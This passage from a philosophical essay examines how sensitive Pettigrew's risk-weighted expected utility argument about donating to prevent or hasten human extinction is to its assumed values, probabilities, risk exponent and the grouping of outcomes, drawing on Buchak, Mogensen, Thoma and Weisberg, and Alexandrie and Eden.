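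The first of these figures is hard to defend against the second. Someone who thinks an ordinary year is worth even a hundredth of the best possible year would value the middling future at 10^17, and REU would then favour the Happy Future Fund for any k below about 1,100. Someone who thinks mediocre lives contain slightly more suffering than happiness would give the middling future a negative value, which strengthens the case for the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew's figure is so close to zero that a small change in the assumed value of an ordinary year is enough to reach either view.

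In the January 2022 draft, Pettigrew valued the middling future at 10^13, which equals the value of a thousand years of the long happy future and is a hundred times his later figure. With that value in the later scenario, the left-hand side of the condition is about ten times the right-hand side at k = 1.5, and the Quiet End Foundation wins only if k is above about 229. A donor that risk-averse would treat a 99% chance of creating 100 happy lives as worth about 10 happy lives.

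The Quiet End Foundation still came out ahead in the January draft at k = 1.5, because donations there didn't change the probabilities in proportion. A donation to the foundation removed a fifth of the chance of the long miserable future while barely changing the chance of the middling one. By that draft's numbers, doing nothing has an REU of nearly 10 trillion units, and certain extinction is worth only a million. The risk-averse donor was therefore paying for a small step towards an outcome the donor should consider far worse than the status quo. With proportional changes, the Happy Future Fund would have come out ahead on the draft's own values and probabilities.

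Pettigrew doesn't vary the middling future's value by itself in either the working paper or the version published in *The Monist*. But he raises it along with the happy future's value when he adds extra minds, and says that this widens the gap between the charities. That is correct if the middling future's value grows by about the same factor as the other two. If it grows much faster, the gap closes and then reverses.

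People in the middling future could also achieve the higher goods, which Pettigrew adds only to the long happy future. If all the art, science and love in a billion mediocre years are worth one ten-millionth of the happiness in the long happy future, the middling future's value rises to 1.1 × 10^12. The donor should then choose the Happy Future Fund for any k up to about 9. To defend that choice, a believer in higher goods doesn't need to claim that they make the long happy future two or three times as good.

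The same goes for a reader who thinks that the end of humanity would be a terrible loss in itself. The condition depends on the gap in value between the middling future and extinction, so lowering the value of extinction has the same effect as raising the value of the middling future. Valuing extinction at about −6 × 10^11 would be enough to change the result at k = 1.5. The middling future also groups very different histories under a single value, so splitting it up is another way to change the result.

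### The probability of the long miserable future

Only the product of the miserable future's probability and its badness appears in the condition, so halving either has the same effect. Under expected utility (k = 1), the Quiet End Foundation would be the better choice only if the worst pain were more than about 100 times as bad as the greatest pleasure is good.

Pettigrew stipulates the 1 in 10 million probability of the long miserable future and doesn't vary it directly in the paper. When a reader asked him in an online discussion what would happen if it were a thousand to a million times lower, he answered that the result is "reasonably sensitive" to it. He added that the more risk-averse donors are, the lower this probability can go before they stop favouring extinction.

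The trade-off is real, but it is much less even than his answer suggests:

| Probability of the long miserable future | Break-even k |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1.20 |
| 1 in 10 million (Pettigrew's figure) | 1.41 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1.94 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 230 |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 460 |

Until the probability of misery falls to about 1 in 100 million, a moderate increase in risk aversion offsets a tenfold fall in that probability. Below that point, the middling future alone outweighs the miserable one, so the donor has reason to prevent extinction even without the long happy future. The Quiet End Foundation would then be the better choice only if k were so high that a 99% chance of a good outcome counted for very little. If the probability of misery is a thousand times lower than Pettigrew's figure, the smallest change the reader asked about, k would have to exceed about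 460. A donor with that k would give up a 99% chance of 100 happy lives for the certainty of one. If the probability is a million times lower, k would have to exceed about 1,150. The verdict is therefore more than "reasonably sensitive" to these changes, since they make the Happy Future Fund the better choice for any believable degree of risk aversion.

The reader had two reasons for thinking the miserable future less likely than Pettigrew assumed. People whose lives were unbearable could kill themselves, which gives some protection against the worst cases. And rulers with enough control to prevent suicide could presumably make their subjects blissful instead, so it isn't clear why they would keep anyone in misery. Pettigrew replied that people often go on living when their lives aren't worth living, because they hope for something better, feel bound to others or have an instinct to survive.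 This is a fair answer to the first point but doesn't address the second. A defender of the scenario could say that rulers may be cruel, or indifferent to suffering that is useful to them. These arguments might persuade someone that the miserable future is very unlikely, but they are too imprecise to separate a probability of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 24 million, which is where the verdict changes at k = 1.5.

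This also limits how far Pettigrew can extend his results in the published version. Some philosophers think that uncertainty about the far future is too deep for a single probability, and would represent it with a set of probabilities. Pettigrew points out that theories of choice using such sets agree that an option is best if it is best under every probability in the set. Since the Quiet End Foundation comes out best across a wide range of probabilities, he concludes that it would be best on these theories too. But he varied the probability of extinction and the size of the gift's effect, the two numbers that barely matter. If the set includes both 1 in 10 million and 1 in 30 million for the long miserable future, the best option at k = 1.5 depends on which of the two is used, and the theories disagree about what to do in that case.

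### Changing several numbers at once

Smaller changes can reverse the verdict when combined. At k = 1.5, neither making the long happy future 50% more likely nor making the long miserable future a third less likely is enough alone, but the two changes together narrowly reverse it.

A different kind of joint change keeps the odds between the two extreme futures the same. The hundred-to-one odds that Pettigrew grants longtermists look generous, but under REU it also matters how likely the happy future is in absolute terms. If we leave out the middling future, which adds little when the extreme futures are likelier, and keep the two extremes equal in size, the condition for preventing extinction becomes

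P(happy)^(k − 1) > P(miserable) / P(happy)

With odds of a hundred to one, the right-hand side is 0.01. The break-even k is then about 1.67 if the long happy future has a 1 in 1,000 chance, 2 if it has a 1 in 100 chance, and 3 if it has a 1 in 10 chance. Even though a 1 in 10 chance would also make the long miserable future ten thousand times as likely as Pettigrew assumes, the donor should still be slower to favour extinction.

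Longtermists who accept his odds may therefore reject his verdict simply because they are more hopeful about the long happy future. Someone who gives that future a one in ten chance should keep supporting the Happy Future Fund until k reaches 3. At that level, a 50% chance of creating 100 happy lives is worth less than creating 13 for certain.

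## How should the degree of risk aversion be set?

In the four-future scenario, the donor should switch charities when k passes about 1.41, so recommending either charity requires a reason to set k above or below that value. We can start by working out what each value of k implies for ordinary gambles. It is harder to decide whose attitude to risk should count when a choice affects billions of other people.

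### What values of k mean

Suppose someone can bet on a coin toss where they lose $100 on tails, and every dollar is worth the same to them. Under REU, they should bet only if they would win at least (2^k − 1) × $100 on heads.

| k | Value of an even chance of 100 or nothing | Smallest prize worth risking $100 for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | $100 |
| 1.41 | about 38 | about $166 |
| 1.5 | about 35 | about $183 |
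| 2 | 25 | $300 |
| 2.58 | about 17 | about $500 |

A person with k = 2 should therefore refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. You can also picture k = 2 as valuing a gamble at what you would get, on average, if you played it twice and kept only the worse result.

Pettigrew opens his paper with a choice between 30 units of some good, such as years of healthy life, and an even chance of 100 units or none. He expects most people to think it permissible to take the 30. Under REU, that choice makes sense only if k is above about 1.74, which supports his view that 1.5 is moderate. But people who think the safe choice is permissible would presumably think the gamble is too, so the example doesn't show that anyone must have a k above 1.41.

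Everyday behaviour is a poor guide to k, because many everyday gambles come in long series. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, compares a coin toss for $10 or nothing with a guaranteed $4. For a single toss, anyone with k above about 1.32 should take the $4. Over a hundred tosses, even someone with k = 2 should gamble, because the series is worth about $472 to them and taking the $4 every time is worth only $400. Two people with quite different values of k may therefore behave alike for most of their lives and disagree only about large gambles that nobody can repeat, such as the one over humanity's future.

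### Buchak's cautious default

Pettigrew's first argument uses the donor's own k, so two donors with the same beliefs and values could have a duty to support opposite charities. Buchak thinks people shouldn't impose their own attitude to risk on others. Under her Risk Principle, someone choosing for another person should use that person's attitude if they know it, and otherwise assume the person is as risk-averse as anyone could reasonably be.

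Her defence is that nobody could then reasonably complain that the chooser took too much risk. For example, a carpool driver who finds the back seatbelts broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them anyway, but not to fix the belts first and arrive late, even if it turns out that they would all have preferred to take the risk. Tastes are different, because someone buying ice cream for a friend has no default flavour to fall back on.

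Buchak suggests, very speculatively, that the limit of reasonable caution is to care about the worse half of the possible outcomes about five times as much as the better half. That corresponds to a k of about 2.58, which she thinks is far more risk-averse than most people are. Since we don't know future people's attitudes to risk, she concludes that we should be very risk-averse in choices that mainly affect them. She developed the argument for climate policy over roughly the next 200 years, but applying a k of 2.58 to the four-future scenario would favour the Quiet End Foundation.

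Under the principle, people who end up with a bad outcome can complain that the chooser took too much risk, but people who end up with a good outcome can't complain that the chooser was too cautious to get them a better one. Buchak admits that she doesn't know why the two complaints should be treated differently. She relies on how well the principle fits our practices, which is weak support for a rule that could decide whether humanity should continue.

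### The hikers

Pettigrew accepts part of the principle because of a case in which eight hikers are roped together near the summit of a snowy mountain. Their leader has reached a dangerous section where, if she falls, she will pull the others down and they will all be badly hurt. She has to decide whether to go on without being able to consult them first. All eight agree about how good reaching the summit would be and how bad an injury would be, but three are risk-averse enough to want to turn back and five want to continue. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that the risk-averse should have more influence than their numbers alone would give them.

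He doesn't think the most cautious attitude should always win. As Buchak states her principle, even a one in a million chance that an acquaintance would refuse a risk is enough to rule it out, which seems to him far too strict. (Buchak allows a softer version, in which good evidence about someone's attitude can replace knowledge.) A government may build nuclear power stations even though some reasonable people are so risk-averse that they would rather go without them. Someone booking a holiday for two may pick a city that could be either good or wonderful over one that is sure to be very good, since neither result would harm anyone.

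Pettigrew's revised principle therefore applies only to choices that might cause harm. It combines the attitudes to risk that everyone affected has, or might have, and gives extra weight to the more risk-averse. He leaves the exact method open but gives a weighted average of people's risk functions as an example. Since studies find that most people are risk-averse, he expects the result to be cautious enough to favour the Quiet End Foundation, whatever the donor's own attitude.

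But with his own numbers, the average favours the Happy Future Fund unless almost everyone is risk-averse. Suppose some people are risk-neutral and the rest have k = 2. The risk-neutral people give the long happy future 100,000 times as much weight as the others do, so the average favours the Happy Future Fund if their attitudes count for more than about 1.8% of it. If the affected population were like the hikers, with five risk-neutral people and three at k = 2, each risk-averse person would have to count about 90 times as much as each risk-neutral person for the average to go against the Fund.

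Averaging the exponents instead of the functions gives a very different answer. The average k for the same eight people is then 1.375, just below the break-even value, and counting each risk-averse person twice raises it to about 1.55. Pettigrew's stronger conclusion, that even risk-neutral donors should help to end humanity, depends on a technical choice he hasn't made.

### Is the hikers' case about risk attitudes at all?

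Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think the leader should turn back for a simpler reason, which is her duty not to expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. The same duty explains why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile procedure on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how risk-averse the patient is. It also explains why you may give a friend a raffle ticket instead of its value in cash, since the ticket can't harm them.

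Pettigrew can accommodate the raffle because his principle covers only harmful risks. Buchak can accommodate the medical case because she leaves open whether consent can justify departing from her default. But once an account includes harm and consent, those two factors explain all three cases, and the hikers' attitudes to risk matter mainly as evidence of what they would agree to.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh don't claim that this duty exists. Even if it does, it gives little support to the Quiet End Foundation. Nobody in the long miserable future would have consented to it, but people alive today haven't consented to extinction either. And a gift to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the miserable future by only about one in a trillion, which is hardly a significant risk.

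Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also see no good reason to favour the risk-averse when combining attitudes to risk. One could give every reasonable attitude equal weight, or rank one option above another only if every reasonable attitude supports that ranking.

### People whose existence depends on the choice

Our choices affect which people will exist in the future, and so their attitudes to risk. This is a version of the non-identity problem. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate it with someone who could have a child in their turbulent twenties or a different child in their stable thirties. The first child would be equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up risk-averse. The second would be sure to have a satisfactory life, and would grow up risk-seeking.

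The parent should wait for the safe option if the first child's attitude to risk decides the matter, but should take the gamble and have the first child if the second child's attitude does. So if the right choice depends on the attitudes of the people it affects, the parent should have had the other child, whichever one they have.

We might try to avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people it would create. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reply with the case of a parent who must choose between living in a suburb and living in a city. The child has an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life in either place, but either life would be slightly better in the suburb. The child would become risk-averse in the suburb and risk-seeking in the city. Since the gamble looks better to a risk-seeker, this approach tells the parent to choose the city, even though the suburb offers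 the same chances of slightly better lives.

A fixed attitude would avoid both puzzles. Buchak's default is fixed as long as we know nothing about the attitudes of future people, and we surely know nothing about the attitudes of people living a million years from now. But this answer again leaves the difference between the two complaints unexplained.

### Two ways to respect an attitude

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, points out that a chooser can apply a risk function to the total welfare of a group, as Pettigrew does, or to each person's welfare separately before adding up the results. The two methods agree for a fixed population if everyone is risk-neutral and accepts the same probabilities. They can disagree if people are risk-averse, even when everyone has the same risk function. Mogensen shows this with two people, Afryea and Beom-seok,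 who both have the preferences that Allais described:

| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| Gamble F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Afryea and Beom-seok both prefer F, which gives Afryea $1 million for certain and gives Beom-seok a 10% chance of $5 million instead of an 11% chance of $1 million. But in each column, the two gambles pay out the same two amounts and differ only in who gets which. Total welfare is therefore the same under both, and Pettigrew's method ranks them equally. Mogensen argues that anyone who respects their attitudes should choose F, while someone who cares only about how good the outcomes are has no reason to prefer it.

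In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew replies that the chooser has to justify only the risk attitude, not the final choice, to the people affected. The utilitarian aim leaves the attitude to risk open, just as it leaves open which probabilities to use when reasonable people disagree about whether share prices will rise. Relying on the attitudes of the people affected settles which attitude to use without changing what counts as valuable.

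Mogensen answers that if only good outcomes matter, and no risk attitude is better than another for pursuing them, there is no reason to favour the risk attitudes of the people affected. A duty to use those attitudes must come from respect for those people. But a chooser who picks E can't defend the choice to Afryea and Beom-seok by citing their own risk function, because any risk function would have allowed it. This seems right, and it is a problem for Pettigrew's second argument, which he presented as advice for people who care only about outcomes.

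Pettigrew noticed that his method can override a unanimous preference, and he blamed this on letting people differ in their attitudes to risk. But Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude, so the conflict comes from risk aversion itself, and agreeing on a value of k wouldn't remove it. Their case resembles one in Nebel (2020). *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* argues that Buchak's way of deriving principles for distribution can lead to choices that everyone affected opposes, and to choices that guarantee a worse distribution.

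The second method respects the preference for F, but it requires everyone to have a level of welfare in every outcome. Most of the people in the long futures would never exist if humanity died out this century, and Mogensen does not find it credible that people who never exist have a welfare of zero. We could count only the people who are certain to exist, but that would leave out almost everyone in the distant future.

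Another repair is to add up risk-weighted welfare within each possible population and then apply the risk function again across the populations. In Mogensen's example with k = 2, if the only change to a gamble is that one outcome gains an extra person with a life worth living, this method lowers the gamble's value from 6.67 to 4.56. He knows of no principle that both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population can vary. He hasn't proved that none exists, and his objection doesn't affect a donor who uses their own k.

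### If nobody can agree on k

The proposals lead to different verdicts in the four-future scenario:

| Rule for setting the attitude to risk | Better charity |
|---|---|
| Use the donor's own attitude | Quiet End Foundation if k is above about 1.41, otherwise the Happy Future Fund |
| Use Buchak's limit of reasonable caution (k of about 2.58) | Quiet End Foundation |
| Average people's risk functions, some with k = 1 and the rest with k = 2 | Happy Future Fund, unless the risk-neutral have less than about 1.8% of the say |
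| Rank the charities only if all reasonable attitudes agree | No ranking, if those attitudes run from k = 1 to k = 2.58 |

Unless people agree on one of these rules, the scenario supports only a conclusion that depends on k. Someone who accepts every probability and value in the scenario can still refuse to support the Quiet End Foundation by arguing for a lower k or a different rule for choosing k.

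Other choices don't require such a precise value of k. In Buchak's climate example, unlimited emissions give future people a 5% chance of a disaster worth −10,000 and otherwise an outcome worth 500. Limiting emissions cuts the chance of disaster to 1% but lowers the value of the outcome without a disaster to 0. A risk-neutral person should allow unlimited emissions, and anyone with k above about 1.18 should limit them, so people who disagree about whether k should be 1.4 or 2.6 can still agree on the policy.

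## Does it matter how finely the outcomes are divided?

How finely we divide the outcomes can make a large difference under REU, but it makes none under expected utility as long as we give each group the average value of its members. Suppose a small part of Pettigrew's middling future is much better than the rest. Under REU, a donor with k = 1.5 should then favour extinction if we list the two parts separately, and survival if we group them at their average.

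### Small and grand worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of modern expected utility theory, pointed out that every choice has countless possible outcomes. A cook who makes a large omelette might enjoy it, burn it or share it with a friend. A grand-world description of a choice separates all the outcomes that differ in any way the chooser cares about. A small-world description, such as "large omelette", lumps many of them together.

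Savage summed up his approach in the proverb "Look before you leap", and the opposite approach in "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" (quoted by his son in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, 2020). Nobody can look ahead to everything, however, and Binmore stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (2017) that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. A scenario that sorts the whole future of humanity into four outcomes treats about the largest choice anyone could face as a small world.

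Replacing a group of outcomes with a single outcome doesn't change expected utility, as long as the single outcome has the group's total probability and its probability-weighted average utility. Each outcome adds its probability times its utility to the total, so the single outcome adds the same amount as the group did.

REU weights each improvement by the chance of getting it or something better, so what one outcome contributes depends on the others. Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, illustrate this with a gamble that has equal chances of 0, 1 and 2. With k = 2, it is worth

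(2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1 = 5/9

They then group the two lower outcomes. An even chance of 0 or 1 has an REU of 1/4 by itself, so the gamble becomes a 2/3 chance of 1/4 and a 1/3 chance of 2, which is worth

1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4 = 4/9

Giving the group its ordinary average of 1/2 doesn't help, because the gamble is then worth 2/3. The group would need a value of 3/8 to give the right answer, and that value works only for this gamble. If the third outcome were −1 instead of 2, the group would need a value of 1/4. An even chance of 0 or 1 therefore has no fixed value that we could use in every scenario where it occurs.

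Buchak accepts this, and holds that REU applies only to outcomes whose value depends on nothing further. This is hard to satisfy in practice, because anyone using REU needs to know how good and bad outcomes are spread within each group, while for expected utility it is enough that the group averages are about right.

### The Allais paradox in a grand world

Thoma and Weisberg ask whether REU still does what it was designed to do once we describe the outcomes more fully. Its best-known advantage is that it permits the usual preferences in the Allais paradox. People usually prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, REU with k = 2 produces both preferences.

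But a life with an extra million dollars can still go well or badly. Illness, a lawsuit or a stock market crash could cancel the gain. Thoma and Weisberg therefore replace each prize with a normal distribution, or bell curve, of how life might turn out. The curves are centred on 0, 1 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Option | REU with fixed prizes | REU with a distribution for each prize |
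|---|---|---|
| $1 million for certain | 1 | .887 |
| 89% chance of $1 million, 10% of $5 million, 1% of nothing | .9901 | .900 |
| 10% chance of $5 million | .02 | −.073 |
| 11% chance of $1 million | .0121 | −.079 |

REU now ranks the gamble above the certain million, and it still ranks the 10% chance of $5 million first in the other choice. Expected utility gives the same two preferences with these utilities, so REU no longer produces the pattern it was meant to explain.

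The added uncertainty lowers the value of the certain million by about .113 and that of the gamble by only about .090, because the gamble's outcomes were already spread out. The certain million was ahead by only about .01, so this difference is enough to make the gamble rank higher.

Thoma and Weisberg tried to recover the usual preferences by changing the numbers:

- With the standard deviation kept at 0.2, they tried exponents from 1 to 10. A high enough k does make the certain million better than the gamble, but by then the 11% chance of $1 million has already overtaken the 10% chance of $5 million. No exponent gave both preferences.
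- Larger standard deviations, up to 1, only increased the gamble's lead over the certain million.
- With a standard deviation of 0.1, any k from 2.05 to almost 2.9 works. At 0.19, k has to lie in a narrow range between 2.5 and 2.6.
- They also let money reduce uncertainty, since a rich person is harder to ruin. Some combinations worked, but only with k between about 2.1 and 2.7 and with very little uncertainty about life with either prize.

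They find the small standard deviations hard to believe. Even at 0.2, someone would have to be more than 99.9999% sure that life without the million will be worse than they would normally expect life with it to be. They also think that a very common preference shouldn't depend on such a precise degree of risk aversion. They claim only that nobody has yet produced a plausible grand-world model that fits the Allais preferences, not that REU is inconsistent with them. A different risk function or a more realistic picture of life after a windfall might do better.

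### Buchak's reply

Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, thinks that $5 million is worth less than twice as much as $1 million to most people, and suggests a ratio of 1.3 to 1. She also argues that bell curves misrepresent the effect of money. A million dollars opens up many new possibilities and makes the worst outcomes much less likely, so the distribution of outcomes with the money should have a high peak and a long tail towards bad outcomes, while the distribution without it should have a lower peak and a long tail towards good ones.

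With these changes, REU fits the usual preferences at k = 2 and with a spread of up to 0.17. Life without the million then has a 0.3% chance of going better than the halfway point between the two peaks, and life with it has a 0.3% chance of going worse than that point. So the chance that the million leaves someone worse off than they would have been without it is at most 0.6%. That is much more believable than the near-certainty in the bell-curve models, though perhaps still low, given that illness or bereavement could upset a life. Buchak calls all such models speculative, because nobody knows how most people think about these sums.

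Her second reply, which doesn't depend on any model, is that people who consider a thought experiment are supposed to accept its terms. Someone who answers a trolley problem by offering to jump onto the tracks hasn't done so, and neither has someone who responds to Allais's problem by worrying that $1 million might ruin their life. If people treat the prizes as final outcomes, their reasoning is sound and REU captures it. That reasoning doesn't apply if the prizes are really gambles, in which case REU correctly doesn't support the preferences.

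This seems a fair defence of REU as a theory of what reasonable people may care about, but it is less helpful to someone applying the theory to a real decision. The intuition in its favour comes from a case with a guaranteed outcome, and a donor choosing between charities has no such option. Thoma and Weisberg add that if people can't describe a decision in full, expected utility may be the better shortcut, even for those who accept REU. Buchak holds that, under some plausible assumptions, the two rules recommend nearly the same choices in grand-world problems, and expected utility gives the same answer in a small world as in a grand one. But this depends on the assumptions. In the four-future scenario the two rules rank the charities in opposite orders, and describing the middling future in more detail doesn't necessarily make the rules agree.

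### What Easwaran's generalisation changes

In *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, Easwaran (2026) generalizes REU in two ways that bear on how finely we divide outcomes. One extends the rule to continuous distributions, so a chooser with such a distribution doesn't need to sort the possibilities into groups. Thoma and Weisberg had used a similar formula for their bell curves.

Easwaran also allows infinite risk weights. In Buchak's version, R(x) runs from 0 to 1, but he considers functions such as R(x) = −log(1 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. A chooser with this function always prefers the option whose worst outcome is less bad. If two options have the same worst outcome, the chooser compares their other outcomes. Under the classic maximin rule, which compares only worst outcomes, the two options would be equally good.

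Neither change makes REU independent of how outcomes are grouped, since an outcome's weight still depends on the chance of doing better. Infinite weights make the problem worse. Doing nothing and both of Pettigrew's charities have the long miserable future as their worst outcome, so Easwaran's rule compares them by everything else. With the function above, a gift that raises the probability of the long miserable future by a relative 1% does the same harm whether that probability started at 1 in 10 million or 1 in 10 trillion. The verdict therefore depends on whether the person who builds the scenario lists the least likely horrors separately or merges them into a milder outcome.

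### Splitting the middling future

Pettigrew treats all the possibilities within the middling future as roughly equally good, which is hard to believe when that outcome has a probability of about 99%. Suppose instead that 1% of that probability belongs to futures worth 10^14 units, as much as ten thousand years of the long happy future, and the rest to futures worth 10^11, as before.

The four-future condition favours preventing extinction if its left-hand side is greater than 10^12. At k = 1.5, that side now has three parts:

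- The long happy future adds 3.16 × 10^11, as before.
- The step from extinction up to 10^11 adds 0.99 × 10^11, as before.
- The step from 10^11 up to 10^14 has a probability of about 0.0099. This gives it a weight of about 0.00099, so it adds another 0.99 × 10^11.

The total is about 5.1 × 10^11, so the Quiet End Foundation still wins. But someone who had estimated the middling future's average value would have used 1.1 × 10^12 for it. With that figure, the left-hand side is about 1.4 × 10^12 and the Happy Future Fund wins. Both descriptions use the same beliefs and values, and under expected utility they give the same result.

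| Description of the middling future | Left-hand side at k = 1.5 | Better charity at k = 1.5 | Break-even k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pettigrew's single value of 10^11 | 4.15 × 10^11 | Quiet End Foundation | 1.41 |
| 1% worth 10^14 and the rest 10^11, listed separately | 5.1 × 10^11 | Quiet End Foundation | 1.42 |
| The same, grouped at the average | 1.4 × 10^12 | Happy Future Fund | 9.4 |
| The same, grouped at the risk-weighted average | 5.1 × 10^11 | Quiet End Foundation | 1.42 |

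Under REU, the separate listing is correct because it is closer to the grand world. Grouping the outcomes at their average leaves out a risk that REU is supposed to take into account, because it treats a 1% chance of something very good as a modest, nearly certain benefit.

The last row gives the group its own REU, about 2.0 × 10^11 at k = 1.5. This works almost perfectly here, though the method isn't reliable in general. With R(x) = x^k, a group can be replaced by its REU without error if no outcome outside it is better than its members. Here only the long happy future is better than the middling one, and its probability is just 1 in 100,000, so the error is tiny. The method failed in Thoma and Weisberg's example because they grouped the two worst outcomes, which left a third of the probability on better ones.

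### A condition for any number of futures

The same reasoning extends to any number of futures, as long as a gift still changes the probabilities of all the surviving futures in proportion. Set the value of extinction to zero and list the futures that are better than extinction in order, from v₁ to the best, vₘ. Let Q₁ be the chance of a future worth at least v₁, Q₂ the chance of one worth at least v₂, and so on. The donor should try to prevent extinction if

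Q₁^k × v₁ + Q₂^k × (v₂ − v₁) + … + Qₘ^k × (vₘ − vₘ₋₁) > B

where B is the sum of the badness of every future worse than extinction, each multiplied by its probability. The left-hand side is the REU the world would have if extinction replaced all the futures that are worse than it. B is an ordinary expected value. It is an approximation that holds when the bad futures are improbable, and at k = 1.5 the error is only about half a percent even if their combined probability is 1%.

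How we divide the bad futures therefore hardly matters. If we split the long miserable future's probability equally between a future half as bad and one 1.5 times as bad, B would stay at 10^12. But dividing the long happy future in the same way would lower its contribution at k = 1.5 from 3.16 × 10^11 to about 2.70 × 10^11. For any k above 1, spreading out a group of good futures around the same average lowers the left-hand side.

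More detail can therefore help the Quiet End Foundation. If Pettigrew's 10^11 is meant as the average value of the middling future, dividing that future into better and worse parts only weakens the case for survival. More detail helps the Happy Future Fund if 10^11 is a typical value and the scenario has left out some better possibilities.

The scenario leaves a lot of room for such omissions. It includes no outcome with a value between 10^11 and 10^19, a range that runs from a decade of the long happy future to a billion years of it. Adding a future worth 10^17, or ten million years at the highest level of happiness, would reverse the verdict at k = 1.5 if its probability were about 1 in 3,000.

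Pettigrew also leaves out moderately bad futures, and including them has the opposite effect. Suppose another 1% of the middling future's probability belongs to futures worth −10^14. This adds about 9.9 × 10^11 to B, nearly doubling it, while the equally likely futures worth +10^14 added only a tenth as much to the other side. The break-even k falls to about 1.35. Grouping all of these futures at their average would hide this change, because the good and bad ones would cancel out.

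At k = 1.5, a good future with probability P at the top of the ranking gets roughly √P times the weight of an equally likely future that is as bad as the first is good. That is about a tenth when P is 1% and a hundredth when P is 1 in 10,000. Adding good and bad futures in matching pairs will therefore strengthen the case for the Quiet End Foundation. A longtermist who wants to defend the Happy Future Fund with a more detailed scenario has to argue that the omitted good futures are far more likely than the omitted bad ones, or far better than the bad ones are bad.

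### Catastrophes short of extinction

Pettigrew's scenario has no outcome in which a catastrophe kills most people but not everyone. If humanity recovers, leaving this out is harmless, since a few bad centuries barely affect a history of a billion years. Parfit's view of the two nuclear wars relied on the same idea.

Alexandrie and Eden (2023), in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, test the assumption of recovery against economists' models of population. They assume that governments care only about people alive today and divide a fixed budget among efforts to prevent various catastrophes so that an extra dollar saves the same number of current lives wherever they spend it. A small donor who cares equally about all generations should then rank the catastrophes by the share of all current and future lives that would be lost, divided by the share of current lives that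 would be lost. Both shares are 100% for extinction, so its ratio is 1. If the population recovers from every smaller catastrophe, their ratios are all below 1 and preventing extinction is the best use of the donor's money.

Whether the population recovers depends on how many children the survivors have. Alexandrie and Eden consider three models:

- In a social model, norms about family size determine how many children people have. If half the population dies, the survivors have families of the usual size and the population stays 50% lower than it would have been. The ratio is 1 for a catastrophe of any size.
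- In the Malthusian model, natural resources limit the population. The survivors have more land and resources each, so they have more children until the population is back at its limit. The ratio is below 1.
- In the Barro-Becker model, the standard economic model of modern fertility, parents care about both consumption and children. A shortage of workers raises wages. Higher wages make children more affordable, but also make the time spent raising them more costly.

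With standard parameter values, the Barro-Becker model implies that the population partly recovers from a catastrophe that kills less than about 13% of people. If more die, the survivors have so few children that the long-run loss is proportionally greater than the initial one. The ratio of long-run to initial loss is highest when about 35% die. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum about the chapter's 2025 version, *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, puts this peak at just under 2.4, which would mean a long-run population more than 80% lower. Alexandrie and Eden warn against reading much into the calibration and take it to show only that such ratios are possible.

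Their more robust result concerns catastrophes that destroy capital as well as people. If a nuclear war kills half the population and destroys half the factories, houses and machines, each survivor has as much capital as before. Wages stay the same, so the survivors have no economic reason to change how many children they have, and the population stays 50% lower. The Malthusian model can still predict recovery in this case, but Alexandrie notes in a summary of the chapter that it can't if the war also destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

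Most economists think that the Malthusian model fits modern societies badly, because fertility has fallen as incomes have risen. It might fit again in the distant future, for example if groups with high fertility make up most of the population. That possibility matters a great deal, because the argument concerns a billion years and the Barro-Becker model describes roughly the last century. Alexandrie and Eden acknowledge the problem when they calculate that a package of bed nets and capital investment, at $45,000 per life saved, would add about 1,000 times as many future lives per dollar as a published estimate gives for biosecurity. The calculation assumes that the Barro-Becker model holds indefinitely, and they don't regard the result as reliable.

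Another objection in the forum post is that donors can't buy protection against a catastrophe of one particular size. Money for pandemic preparedness reduces the chance of mild, severe and extinction-level pandemics together. This makes it harder to show that either preventing smaller catastrophes or preventing extinction is the better investment.

Parfit's comparison depends on whether the population would recover from the 99% war. Suppose a government can remove either a 10% chance of the 99% war or a 1% chance of the total war. It should remove the chance of total war only if the 99% war would eliminate less than a tenth of all future lives. If the population never recovered, the 99% war would eliminate 99% of them, and the larger difference would be between peace and the 99% war, even for someone who counts all generations equally.

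The same omission hardly affects the ranking of Pettigrew's two charities. If there is a 10% chance that a catastrophe permanently halves the population in futures where humanity survives, both the good and the bad futures become smaller on average. At k = 1.5, the left-hand side of the condition falls from 4.15 × 10^11 to about 3.84 × 10^11 and the right-hand side from 10^12 to 9.5 × 10^11, so the Quiet End Foundation still ranks higher.

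Doing nothing is worth about −1.09 trillion units to a donor with k = 1.5. If a catastrophe were certain to halve the population of every long future, happy or miserable, that figure would rise to about −0.55 trillion. Leaving aside the deaths themselves, the donor should therefore see such a catastrophe as an improvement, about half as large as the improvement from extinction.

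## What do extreme outcomes and background uncertainty change?

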